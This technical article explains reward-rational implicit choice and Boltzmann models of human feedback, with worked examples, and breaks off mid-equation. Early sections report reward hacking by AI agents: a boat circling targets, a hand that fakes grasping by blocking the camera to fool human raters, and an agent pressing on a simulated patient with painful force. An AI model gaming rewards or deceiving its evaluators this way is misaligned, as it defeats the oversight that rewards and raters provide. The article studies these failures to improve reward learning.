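# Reward-rational implicit choice as a single model of human feedback

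## The framework and its mathematics

Reward-rational implicit choice is a framework for inferring what a person wants from what they do to guide a machine. It belongs to reward learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program estimates a reward function from human behaviour and then acts to score well on it. A reward function gives each possible run of the machine's behaviour a number for how good it is for the person. By 2020 researchers had separate methods for estimating reward functions from many kinds of behaviour, such as demonstrating a task, picking the better of two attempts, pushing a robot's arm aside and switching the robot off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one model for all of them. The machine treats whatever the person does as a choice from a set of options, and assumes that the person tends to choose options with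 high reward. The choice is "implicit" when nobody states the options.

The framework remains in use. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) use it to model feedback in a study of how a teacher should pick examples for a robot that has to work in several environments.

### Why not write the reward down

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to do whatever earns more reward, so somebody has to supply the reward. One difficulty with writing it by hand is that an exact statement of the goal often gives the program nothing to learn from. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of unexpected machine behaviour, describes the dungeon game NetHack, where winning means fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. Learning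 agents win so rarely that a reward for winning alone provides no usable signal. Designers therefore tend to reward the game's score, which goes up when a player kills monsters, collects gold or descends a level. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters there repeatedly.

An agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners went wrong in much the same way. Players get points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats, and went the wrong way round the track, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

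People retell those anecdotes because they are striking, but Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, measured how often specialists go wrong under easy conditions. They asked 30 experts in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a small grid world in which an agent has to keep itself fed. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent cannot eat while thirsty. Success is measured by the number of time steps, out of 200, that the agent spends not hungry. The experts had to choose only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Yet 53% wrote rewards that failed to encode the task, so an agent that maximised them would not do what the expert intended. And 68% had tuned their reward to the particular algorithm or settings they were using. Booth and colleagues attribute part of the problem to experts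 grading each situation by how good it was compared with the others, whereas the algorithm adds the numbers up over time. The same adding up is how a few points per target came to outweigh finishing the boat race.

Language models have since taken over much of this trial and error. They write reward code, train an agent on it and revise it based on the results. Their rewards typically far surpass the ones that people write, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026). The same study gives reason to doubt that high-scoring agents now behave as intended. On tasks where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's hand-designed reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. Two scripted agents earned about as much, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. An agent for scratching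 a simulated patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The raters were two of the study's authors, so their judgments are limited evidence, but it is clear without them that a walking reward should not score hopping backwards so highly.

Learning the reward from people removes the need to foresee all this, but human judgements are expensive to collect and people can be fooled. In one experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, people watched a robot hand through a single camera and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the written reward and use people's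 preferences between pairs of runs to learn a correction to it. They reason that a reward can produce very bad behaviour and still need repair at only a few points. Jeon and colleagues' framework also uses written rewards, treating the reward an engineer writes down as evidence about the reward the engineer has in mind, to be weighed alongside demonstrations, corrections and other feedback.

### Options, grounding and the choice rule

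A trajectory $\xi$ is the full sequence of states and actions in one run of the machine. Jeon and colleagues consider trajectories of a fixed, finite length and write $\Xi$ for the set of all of them. The reward function $r$, which the machine has to learn, gives each trajectory a number $r(\xi)$.

In the model, a person giving feedback chooses from a set of options called the choice set, $\mathcal{C}$. When a robot shows someone two trajectories and asks for the better one, the choice set is explicit and contains only those two. When someone demonstrates a task, the choice set is implicit. It is taken to be every trajectory the person could have demonstrated, though nobody lists them. An implicit set lets the robot benefit from the person's search through far more options than a screen could show. But Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the robot has to guess what the set was, and a wrong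 guess can make its estimate of the reward worse.

Options need not be trajectories, but the reward function is defined only on trajectories. It does not directly assign a reward to the sentence "Do not go over the water" or to a press of the off switch. The framework therefore uses a grounding function, $\psi$, to map each option to a trajectory or to a probability distribution over trajectories. In a comparison or a demonstration, the option is already a trajectory, so $\psi$ leaves it unchanged. For an instruction, $\psi$ can give equal probability to all the trajectories that comply. An option's reward is then the reward of its trajectory or, if it maps to a distribution, the average reward over that distribution.

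With these pieces in place, the probability that a person with reward function $r$ picks option $c^*$ is

$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c^*)}\left[r(\xi)\right]\right)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\left(\beta \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}\left[r(\xi)\right]\right)}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the trajectories the option leads to. If each option leads to a single trajectory, the numerator is $\exp(\beta \cdot r(\psi(c^*)))$. A person who chooses by this rule is called Boltzmann-rational. The name comes from physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system is in a state with a given energy.

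$\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person picks the best option more reliably. The ratio of two options' probabilities is the exponential of $\beta$ times their difference in reward, because the denominators cancel. With $\beta = 1$, an option whose reward is higher by 2 is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely to be chosen. With $\beta = 2$, it is about 55 times as likely.

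Jeon and colleagues call a type of feedback a reward-rational choice if, given a grounding function, one can model it as a choice, made by this rule, from an explicit or implicit set of options. The definition alone is not very restrictive, since a modeller who is free to invent both the choice set and the grounding function can make a great deal of behaviour fit. The specific set and grounding function proposed for each kind of feedback, and whether they are plausible, therefore matter more than the definition. They expect the framework to cover many kinds of feedback but state that it will not cover all.

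The framework also allows a variant in which options lead to single actions. The model scores an action by its Q-value, the total reward expected from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Larian and colleagues treat demonstrations this way, as a separate choice at each step.

### A robot and a rug

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the kinds of feedback with a small grid world in which a robot travels to a goal near a rug. The reward has separate weights for staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. A reader can check the arithmetic by hand in an even smaller version.

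A robot has to cross a room. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 5, and each step subtracts 1. The short path takes 4 steps, 2 of them on the rug. A detour around the rug takes 6 steps, and a long detour takes 8. The robot does not know whether its owner minds it walking on the rug. Under hypothesis R1 the owner does mind, and each step on the rug subtracts a further 2. Under R2 there is no extra penalty.

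| Path | Steps | Steps on the rug | Reward under R1 | Reward under R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 4 | 2 | 5 − 4 − 4 = −3 | 5 − 4 = +1 |
| Detour | 6 | 0 | 5 − 6 = −1 | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| Long detour | 8 | 0 | 5 − 8 = −3 | 5 − 8 = −3 |

A robot that arrives early waits at the goal without further penalty, so all three trajectories have the same length, as the framework requires. Before any feedback, the robot gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, and it assumes that its owner chooses with $\beta = 1$.

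The hypotheses differ only in the reward they assign to the short path. The detour's reward is 2 higher than the short path's under R1 and 2 lower under R2. The long detour is never the best option. It ties with the short path under R1, where the penalty for two steps on the rug equals the penalty for four extra steps on bare floor.

The example also shows how something other than a path can have a reward. Suppose the owner says "stay off the rug", and the robot grounds the sentence to the detour and the long detour with equal probability. Under either hypothesis, the sentence then has a reward of −2, the average of the two paths' rewards, −1 and −3.

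### From a choice to a belief about the reward

The choice rule runs from reward to behaviour. The machine needs to go the other way, and Bayes' rule does this. Starting from a prior probability $P(r)$ for each candidate reward function, and taking the simple case in which each option leads to one trajectory, the machine's belief after it sees the choice $c^*$ is

$$P(r \mid c^*) = \frac{1}{Z} \cdot \frac{\exp\left(\beta \cdot r(\psi(c^*))\right)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\left(\beta \cdot r(\psi(c))\right)} \cdot P(r)$$

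where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities of all the candidate reward functions add up to one.

The sum in the denominator differs from one candidate reward function to the next. With all three paths in the choice set, the exponentials add up to about 0.47 under R1 and about 3.14 under R2. If the owner takes the detour, its reward is −1 under both hypotheses, so a robot that looked only at the reward of the chosen path would learn nothing. The evidence comes entirely from the rejected paths, which include one much better than the detour under R2 but none under R1. The framework therefore depends heavily on the choice set, and an error about it can lead the robot to a wrong inference even when it has observed the person's behaviour perfectly.

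With three paths and two hypotheses, the calculation takes a minute. For a robot arm, the denominator runs over every trajectory the arm could follow, and $Z$ runs over every candidate reward function, each with its own denominator. Jeon and colleagues note that exact inference is often intractable. Researchers either approximate it or look for the single reward function that makes the observed choices most probable, rather than a full distribution over reward functions.

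Another simplification is to assume that the person makes no mistakes. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, every option short of the best loses its share of the probability, and the person's choice turns into a set of constraints:

$$\text{find } r \text{ such that } r(\psi(c^*)) \geq r(\psi(c)) \quad \text{for all } c \in \mathcal{C}$$

The robot keeps the candidate rewards that satisfy the inequalities and discards the rest. When the reward is a weighted sum of features of the trajectory, each inequality is linear in the weights. Larian and colleagues use this to put demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stop commands into one form. In the rug example, the features are reaching the goal, the number of steps and the number of steps on the rug. Let $k$ be the extra cost of a step on the rug. The short path is worth $1 - 2k$ and the detour is worth $-1$, so an owner's preference for the detour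 implies that $k$ is at least 1. This keeps R1, where $k = 2$, and rules out R2, where $k = 0$.

Constraints are much easier to compute with than probabilities, but they ignore the size of differences in reward, so a reward function that gives every trajectory zero satisfies every constraint anyone could collect. They also don't allow for error. If an owner who minds about the rug cuts across it once in a hurry, the resulting constraint rules out R1, and no amount of careful walking afterwards can restore R1.

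### Why the exponential

Many other rules would also give better options a higher probability. Jeon and colleagues took this one from earlier work and added their own derivation, and an axiomatic argument for it appeared in 2026.

The two-option case is the oldest part of the inheritance. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. With two trajectories the choice rule reduces to

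$$P(\xi_1 \text{ over } \xi_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\left(r(\xi_1) - r(\xi_2)\right)\right)}$$

an S-shaped curve that depends only on the gap between the two rewards. It is the standard assumption when researchers train AI systems on human preferences, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues adopt it with $\beta$ set to 1.

The general case goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce, who in 1959 started from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the ratio of two options' probabilities should not depend on what else is available. An owner who does not mind about the rug takes the short path 7.4 times as often as the detour, and this ratio should stay the same if someone blocks off the long detour. Luce showed that a person who obeys the principle behaves as if each option had a fixed positive value, and chooses each option with probability equal to its value divided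 by the sum of the values of all the available options. Economists call the same rule multinomial logit. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, point out that the classical proofs assume that choices are observed from every possible set of options, or from every pair, and that real datasets typically contain neither.

Luce's rule does not specify how those values depend on reward. Setting the value of an option to $\exp(\beta \cdot r)$ adds the assumption that only differences in reward matter, so that adding 10 to the reward of every option would not change the person's choices. The formula's origin in Luce's rule shows which condition on choice it expresses. Whether people meet that condition is an empirical question, and *Normalization of Consumer Valuations* notes that violations are well documented, both in populations and in single individuals.

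The derivation that Jeon and colleagues contribute starts from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, which is to say that they settle for something good enough. Suppose that the person's choices fall short of the best available reward by an amount $\epsilon$ on average. Many different probability distributions over the options have that average. The principle of maximum entropy recommends the most spread-out of them, on the grounds that any other would build in information that the modeller does not have. The problem is therefore to choose probabilities $p(c)$ that

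$$\text{maximise } -\sum_{c} p(c) \log p(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c} p(c)\, r(\psi(c)) = \max_{c} r(\psi(c)) - \epsilon$$

and that add up to one. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each condition. Call the multiplier on the average reward $\beta$ and the other one $\lambda$. Setting the derivative with respect to each $p(c)$ to zero gives $-\log p(c) - 1 + \beta\, r(\psi(c)) + \lambda = 0$, and so $p(c)$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))$. That is the Boltzmann rule, and $\beta$ has acquired a meaning. The larger the average shortfall, the smaller $\beta$ is. A shortfall near zero sends $\beta$ to infinity, the shortfall of purely random choice gives $\beta = 0$, and anything worse makes $\beta$ negative, which describes a person who favours bad options.

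Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent. This is correct for satisficing as they define it, through an average, but not for Simon's satisficer, who takes an option that clears a threshold. Someone who did that literally would never pick an option below the threshold, whereas the Boltzmann rule gives every option some probability at any finite $\beta$.

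The derivation also differs slightly from how the model is then used. It calculates $\beta$ from a fixed average shortfall, for one reward function at a time, whereas the Bayesian update holds $\beta$ fixed while the reward function varies. In the rug example, with all three paths available, $\beta = 1$ corresponds to an average shortfall of about 0.43 under R1 and about 0.30 under R2, so the robot in effect assumes that its owner would lose slightly more through carelessness if the owner minded about the rug. The difference is minor here, but maximum entropy does not justify it. The derivation does show that the Boltzmann rule is the least committal model for someone who knows only the average shortfall, but this result depends on what the modeller knows and would hold however people behaved.

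The axiomatic argument comes from Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, who looks for principles that single out the Boltzmann rule for an agent that chooses with some randomness. The part that bears on choice probabilities needs two. One is a strengthened form of independence: the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on the difference between their values. The other is monotonicity, which requires a better option always to have the higher probability. Write $g(d)$ for the ratio when the difference is $d$, and take three options, a, b and c. The ratio of a to b, multiplied by the ratio of b to c, has to equal the ratio of a to c, and therefore

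$$g(d_1) \cdot g(d_2) = g(d_1 + d_2)$$

Exponentials are the only increasing functions that turn sums into products in this way, so $g(d) = \exp(\beta d)$ for some positive $\beta$, and the Boltzmann rule follows.

The proof needs the third option. With only two, there is no other ratio that the choice probabilities must match, so any increasing curve satisfies the axioms, including one based on the normal distribution. The axioms therefore do not require the exponential for a choice between two trajectories, the usual format for training on human preferences. Pitis credits this step of the proof to earlier work, including Luce's. The new part of the theorem concerns how highly an agent should value having several options to choose from, which the choice rule of Jeon and colleagues does not use.

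Sensible choice does not require independence either. Pitis gives the example of a chooser who is unsure what the options are worth, draws a guess for each, and takes the option with the highest guess. Suppose option a is worth 2 or 5 with equal probability, and b is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability. Of the four equally likely pairs of guesses, a wins three and b wins one, so the ratio of their choice probabilities is 3 to 1. If we add an option c that is certainly worth 3, a wins two cases, b wins one and c wins one. The ratio between a and b drops to 2 to 1, though neither option has changed. Independence is also a poor assumption when some options are near-copies of others.

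Other derivations give the same formula. One assumes that people perceive the value of each option with some random error, and another that paying attention takes effort. Pitis takes this agreement as a sign that the formula is structurally important. The agreement is weaker support for the formula as a model of people than the number of derivations suggests, because several of them, including the one from random error, assume independence at some point and so share any weakness in that assumption.

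Pitis says explicitly that the axioms prescribe what an artificial agent should do, whereas Luce wanted to model human choice. Jeon and colleagues use the formula as Luce did, to describe the person giving feedback. None of these arguments is evidence that the description is accurate. They make the Boltzmann rule a reasonable assumption before anyone has tested it, and they identify independence as the first thing to test.

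They also leave $\beta$ open. Maximum entropy replaces it with another unknown, the average shortfall, and no axiom determines $\beta$. Pitis shows that choices alone cannot determine it either, because doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves every choice probability unchanged. Behaviour therefore reveals only the product of $\beta$ and the rewards. In the rug example, $\beta = 1$ has a definite meaning only because the rewards are fixed at $-1$ for a step and $5$ for the goal.

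## Comparisons and demonstrations

Comparisons and demonstrations fit the framework more easily than other kinds of feedback, because the person's choice is already a trajectory. They differ only in the choice set, which contains two trajectories for a comparison and every possible trajectory for a demonstration.

### Comparisons

With two options, dividing the numerator and denominator of the choice rule by the numerator gives the Bradley-Terry formula. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives it from errors of perception. Suppose a person sees the reward of each option with an independent random error added, and picks whichever looks better. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, then the difference between two errors follows the logistic distribution, and the formula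 gives exactly the probability of picking the first option. A larger $\beta$ corresponds to smaller errors.

Suppose the robot in the rug example shows its owner the short path and the detour, and the owner picks the detour. The detour's reward is 2 higher under R1 and 2 lower under R2, so with $\beta = 1$ the probability of this answer is 0.88 under R1 and 0.12 under R2. The robot began with even odds, so its belief in R1 rises to 0.88. If the owner gives the same answer again, and any mistakes are independent, the belief rises to 0.98. The robot learns nothing about how much the goal is worth, because both paths reach the goal and the goal's reward cancels.

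Developers use the same formula to train language models. A person reads a prompt $x$ with two responses and marks the better one, $y_w$, and the worse one, $y_l$. A neural network called a reward model gives each response a score, and training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means maximising the average of

$$\log \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\right)\right)}$$

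Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that score well. In the framework, each complete response is one option. Because only differences in score matter, many reward functions fit the same comparison data equally well. Zeng and colleagues point out that fixing the score of one reference response removes this ambiguity.

### Demonstrations

If the robot's owner demonstrates the way by walking the detour, and only the three paths are possible, the probability of this demonstration is 0.787 under R1 and 0.117 under R2. The belief in R1 becomes 0.787 / (0.787 + 0.117), or 0.87. This is slightly lower than after the comparison because the owner could also have chosen the long detour, which is more probable under R1 (11%) than under R2 (2%).

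A real room also contains paths that never reach the goal, so the owner's choice to go there is evidence that the goal is worth reaching. Jeon and colleagues show this in their grid world, where a demonstration rules out every reward function that makes the goal bad, but a comparison between two paths that both end at the goal cannot rule them out.

The sum over all trajectories in the denominator makes demonstrations hard to use. A robot that chooses among four moves at each of 20 steps has about 1.1 trillion possible sequences of moves, and an arm that moves continuously has infinitely many. Jeon and colleagues list three approximations from earlier work. One replaces the reward near the demonstrated trajectory with a quadratic function, which turns the sum into an integral with a known answer. The Laplace approximation does something similar around a peak of the exponentiated reward. Importance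 sampling draws a limited number of trajectories from a convenient distribution and reweights them to correct for drawing some kinds too often. The first two methods can miss a good alternative far from where the quadratic was fitted, such as a route on the other side of an obstacle, and the result of importance sampling depends on which trajectories are drawn.

### When luck affects the outcome

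All this assumes that the person picks a trajectory. If the environment is partly random, the person picks only actions, and chance determines the rest. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that shows why the difference matters. A safe action earns 0. A risky action wins a prize half of the time and loses 10 the other half, so it is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10.

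Suppose a robot does not know whether the prize is worth 11 or 9 to a person, and it watches the person take the risk. If the robot applies the choice rule to whole trajectories with $\beta = 1$, it treats winning, losing and playing safe as three options the person could have picked. If the person wins, the robot learns almost nothing, because nearly anyone would pick a win at either prize. If the person loses, the robot favours 9 over 11 by about 7.4 to 1, because under the rule a larger prize makes picking a loss less likely. But the person made the same decision whether they won or lost, and it was a good decision only if the prize was worth 11.

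The remedy is to score each action by its Q-value, which averages over the luck:

$$P(a \mid s, r) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, Q^*(s, a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta \, Q^*(s, a'))}$$

Here $s$ is the person's situation and the sum runs over the actions available there. If the prize is worth 11, the risky action has a Q-value of 0.5 and the person takes it with probability 0.62. If the prize is worth 9, the Q-value is −0.5 and the probability is 0.38. Seeing the person take the risk therefore favours 11 over 9 by about 1.6 to 1, whether or not the person goes on to win. For a longer demonstration, the robot multiplies the probabilities of the separate steps.

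Jeon and colleagues mention this variant in a footnote and do not argue for it, but it is hard to avoid in a random environment. Its drawbacks are that the robot must work out the best possible behaviour under each candidate reward function before computing any Q-value, and must assume that the person knows the odds. Nothing is random in the rug example, so if the owner commits to one of the three paths at the first step, the Q-values equal the rewards of the paths and the results above do not change.

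### Near-copies in the choice set

The rug example has one short path, but a real rug can be crossed in many slightly different ways. Suppose there are ten, each with 4 steps of which 2 are on the rug. The owner's taste and carefulness are as before. The robot's conclusions change considerably:

| Paths across the rug | Probability of the detour under R1 | Probability of the detour under R2 | Belief in R1 if the owner takes the detour | Belief in R2 if the owner crosses the rug |
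|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.787 | 0.117 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Ten | 0.402 | 0.013 | 0.97 | 0.64 |

The rule counts every copy of the short path as a separate option. Taking the detour therefore looks like strong evidence that the owner minds about the rug, since the owner has passed up ten short paths, while crossing the rug looks like weak evidence of anything, since the owner has picked one of many similar paths. This happens because of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which fixes the ratio between the probabilities of the detour and any one short path, so each added copy lowers the probability of the detour.

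The economist Gerard Debreu criticised Luce's rule on these grounds in 1960. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) argue that the problem is worse for robots than for shoppers, because trajectories form a continuum where almost every option has near-copies, some many more than others. A path across open floor, for example, has far more near-copies than one squeezed between two obstacles. The Boltzmann rule therefore makes a robot learn too much from demonstrations with few near-copies and too little from those with many.

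Their repair, called LESS for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections", divides each trajectory's weight by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi, \xi')}$$

The function $s$ measures how similar two trajectories are in their features. It is scaled for convenience to equal 1 for identical trajectories, and it falls towards 0 along a bell curve as their features differ more. If the ten short paths are treated as identical to one another and unlike either detour, each has its weight divided by ten, so together they count as one path. The probability of the detour then returns to 0.787 under R1 and 0.117 under R2.

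Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on 80 people recruited online, 3 of whom failed an attention check. One group saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle, two mirror-image paths around it, and a worse path straight through it. Of those who took one of the good paths, 47.5% went left. The other group saw the same grid with two more paths on the right, each with the same length and number of turns as the original one. The Boltzmann rule predicts that the share going left would fall to 23%, while LESS predicts that it would stay at 47.5%. The observed share was 41%.

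That result counts against the Boltzmann rule more clearly than it supports LESS. The second group's choices differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4). The group had only 37 people, so the test could have missed a moderate effect of the added paths. Each person also made only one choice, between lines drawn on a grid.

A second experiment tested whether a robot would draw the same conclusion about people's rewards from different samples of trajectories. Twelve people guided a seven-jointed arm that was carrying a coffee mug, in one task keeping it away from a laptop. The robot could not list every trajectory, so it estimated the denominator from samples of 10 to 1,000. For the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent conclusions than the Boltzmann rule with samples of 10, 30 or 100, and there was no difference with larger samples.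 When the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations, the Boltzmann rule was more consistent. They suggest that a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominate the pooled Boltzmann estimate and pull it in the same direction every time, which would make it consistent but not necessarily accurate. The true rewards for these tasks were unknown, so the experiment cannot show which method was more accurate.

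LESS also needs a suitable list of features. If a robot's features don't include whether a path goes left or right, it can't detect that three right-hand paths are alike. The duplicates problem is a defect of the Boltzmann rule, and LESS fixes it in clear cases such as the ten short paths, but only by adding another assumption about which options seem similar to the person.

### What people judge when they watch a clip

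The trajectories so far have been complete runs. These can be long, so researchers often show people short clips instead and must then define a clip's reward. They usually use the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards earned during the clip.

Suppose the owner does not mind about the rug (R2) and compares two clips, one showing the first two steps of the short path and the other the first two steps of the long detour. Each clip has a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that the owner is equally likely to choose either. But the goal is 2 steps away after the first clip and 6 steps away after the second, whether the robot carries on or turns back, so it would be odd for the owner to be indifferent.

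Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the best behaviour can expect from situation $s$ onwards. For a clip $\sigma$, they add up the shortfall of each action:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

"Segment regret" is a convenient name for this, to keep it apart from the reward that a robot loses by acting on a wrongly learned reward function. The person then chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the negative of segment regret in place of reward. If nothing is random, the values in the middle of the clip cancel and leave

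$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[ \sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) \right]$$

In the example, the best achievable total from the start is 1. The first clip earns −2 and ends where the best achievable remaining total is 3, so its segment regret is 1 − (−2 + 3) = 0. The second also earns −2 but ends where the best remaining total is −1, so its segment regret is 1 − (−2 − 1) = 4. With $\beta = 1$, the owner prefers the first clip with probability 0.98.

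To see whether partial return or segment regret better describes people's preferences, Knox and colleagues taught participants a reward function and then asked them to choose between pairs of clips. The task was to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid, with $50 for reaching the destination, a loss of $50 for hitting a sheep, and small costs for driving. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They measured each model's prediction error as the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each answer. The error was 0.57 for segment regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for a model that always assigns 50%. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more.

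The improvement is clear, but neither model predicts individual answers well. A score of 0.57 means the model typically gave the person's answer a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. Part of the remaining error was unavoidable because people could also answer that two clips were equally good.

The difference mattered more for the behaviour a program learned from the preferences. With roughly 20 to 90 preferences, learning with segment regret led to near-optimal driving more often than learning with partial return. With about 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had collected a second batch of clips specifically to help partial return. Without that batch, learning with partial return produced driving that was worse than random.

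One reason for such failures is that partial return can leave the aim of a task undetermined. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and a run ends when the robot reaches the goal. Adding 2 to the reward of every step makes it +1, and the best plan is then to wander forever. The addition changes the partial returns of two equally long clips by the same amount, so preferences between them can't show which reward function is the true one. Knox and colleagues prove that if people's preferences follow segment regret instead, a reward function learned from unlimited data always has the same optimal behaviour as the true one. The framework of Jeon and colleagues avoids this particular problem by giving all trajectories the same length.

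There is a good reply on behalf of the framework. Segment regret goes into the same exponential formula as reward does, so the delivery-van data are no argument against the choice rule. They are an argument against leaving a clip ungrounded. A grounding function could instead map the clip to the complete trajectories that the person expects to follow from it. The average reward of those trajectories is the reward in the clip plus whatever the person expects afterwards. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study this quantity under the name of bootstrapped return:

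$$\sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{\text{end}})$$

Here $V$ is the person's own estimate of future reward, which may be wrong. If two clips start in the same state, the environment is deterministic, and the person's estimates are correct, this model gives the same choice probabilities as segment regret. For complete runs that start in the same state and end at the goal, partial return also gives the same probabilities.

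The models lead to different conclusions when the person is mistaken about how the world works. Marklund and Van Roy describe a robot on a grid with a treasure to its right. A person who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, may prefer a clip in which the robot moves to the left edge. A robot with a correct model of the grid that interprets this preference as based on segment regret infers that the person wants it to be at the left edge. A robot that fits $r$ and $V$ separately can attribute the preference to the person's belief about the future.

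They prove that this separation works in general if the person compares clips by imagining a future in which the effects of any one clip eventually fade. Permanent damage would violate this assumption. They also simulated two people with the same goal but different beliefs on a 5-by-5 grid, and recovered the same reward function from both. They needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward range, which is a lot for 25 squares. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same square, because the person's estimates of the future then cancel. All the choosers were simulated, so the study shows what a robot could learn from people who choose this way, but not whether real people do. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) has since adopted the same model of choice.

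A robot that wrongly assumes partial return can still behave well. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), by some of the researchers behind the delivery-van study, examines this mistake. If people judge by segment regret, the robot learns how good each action is compared with the best one, and treats that as the reward. According to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), maximising this substitute still leads to equivalent optimal behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy's results suggest a limit, since their guarantee for such substitutes holds only in the environment the person had in mind. In the rug example, the robot would learn a penalty of 2 for each of the first two steps of the long detour. If the owner then moved the goal to that side of the room, those steps would still carry the same penalties.

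Segment regret also assumes that people imagine perfect behaviour after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, suggest that people instead imagine the behaviour they think the machine is capable of. For example, a short road along a cliff is the better choice for a perfect driver but a terrible one for a clumsy driver. They showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it crashing, then asked everyone to choose between faster and more cautious driving. With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crashes chose caution more often (p = 0.015). The effect was small, the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, likewise assume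 that people extrapolate from the behaviour they are watching, because people may not know what the best behaviour would be.

How people judge clips also depends on what they are asked. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to move people's preferences towards either the partial return model or the regret model. Showing people each clip's partial return or segment regret shifted their preferences towards that quantity, as did training them to calculate it. Changing only the question had a weaker effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers towards partial return, but asking which path reflected better decision-making made no significant difference. With only nine people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, a designer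 who has to assume partial return can make that assumption more accurate by wording the question to suit it.

The dispute has mattered little for most language-model training. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, people usually compare complete responses, and the differences between the models largely disappear when there is only a single step. The dispute matters more when people judge unfinished work. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply a version of segment regret to partial chains of reasoning, arguing that a reader judges a step in a proof by where it seems to lead. They report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning and human preference data. These gains are indirect evidence about how readers judge, because a method can help a model learn without describing the people who labeled the data.

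## Physical corrections

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee to a table, and its owner pushes the arm down because they think the mug is too high. Under the most common control method, the arm gives way to the push and then returns to its planned path, so the owner has to keep pushing until the task is over. A robot that treats the push as evidence about the reward function can keep the mug low after the owner lets go.

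The choice set for a correction contains every push the person could have made, including no push. Jeon and colleagues describe a push as a change $\Delta q$ in the arm's configuration (its joint angles) at one moment. Because a push is not itself a trajectory, the grounding function maps it to the trajectory it represents.

### From a push to a path

Let $\xi_R$ be the robot's planned trajectory, lasting from time 0 to time $T$, and let the push come at time $t$. The grounding function maps the push to the solution of

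$$\min_{\xi} \|\xi - \xi_R\|_A^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \xi(0) = \xi_R(0), \quad \xi(T) = \xi_R(T), \quad \xi(t) = \xi_R(t) + \Delta q$$

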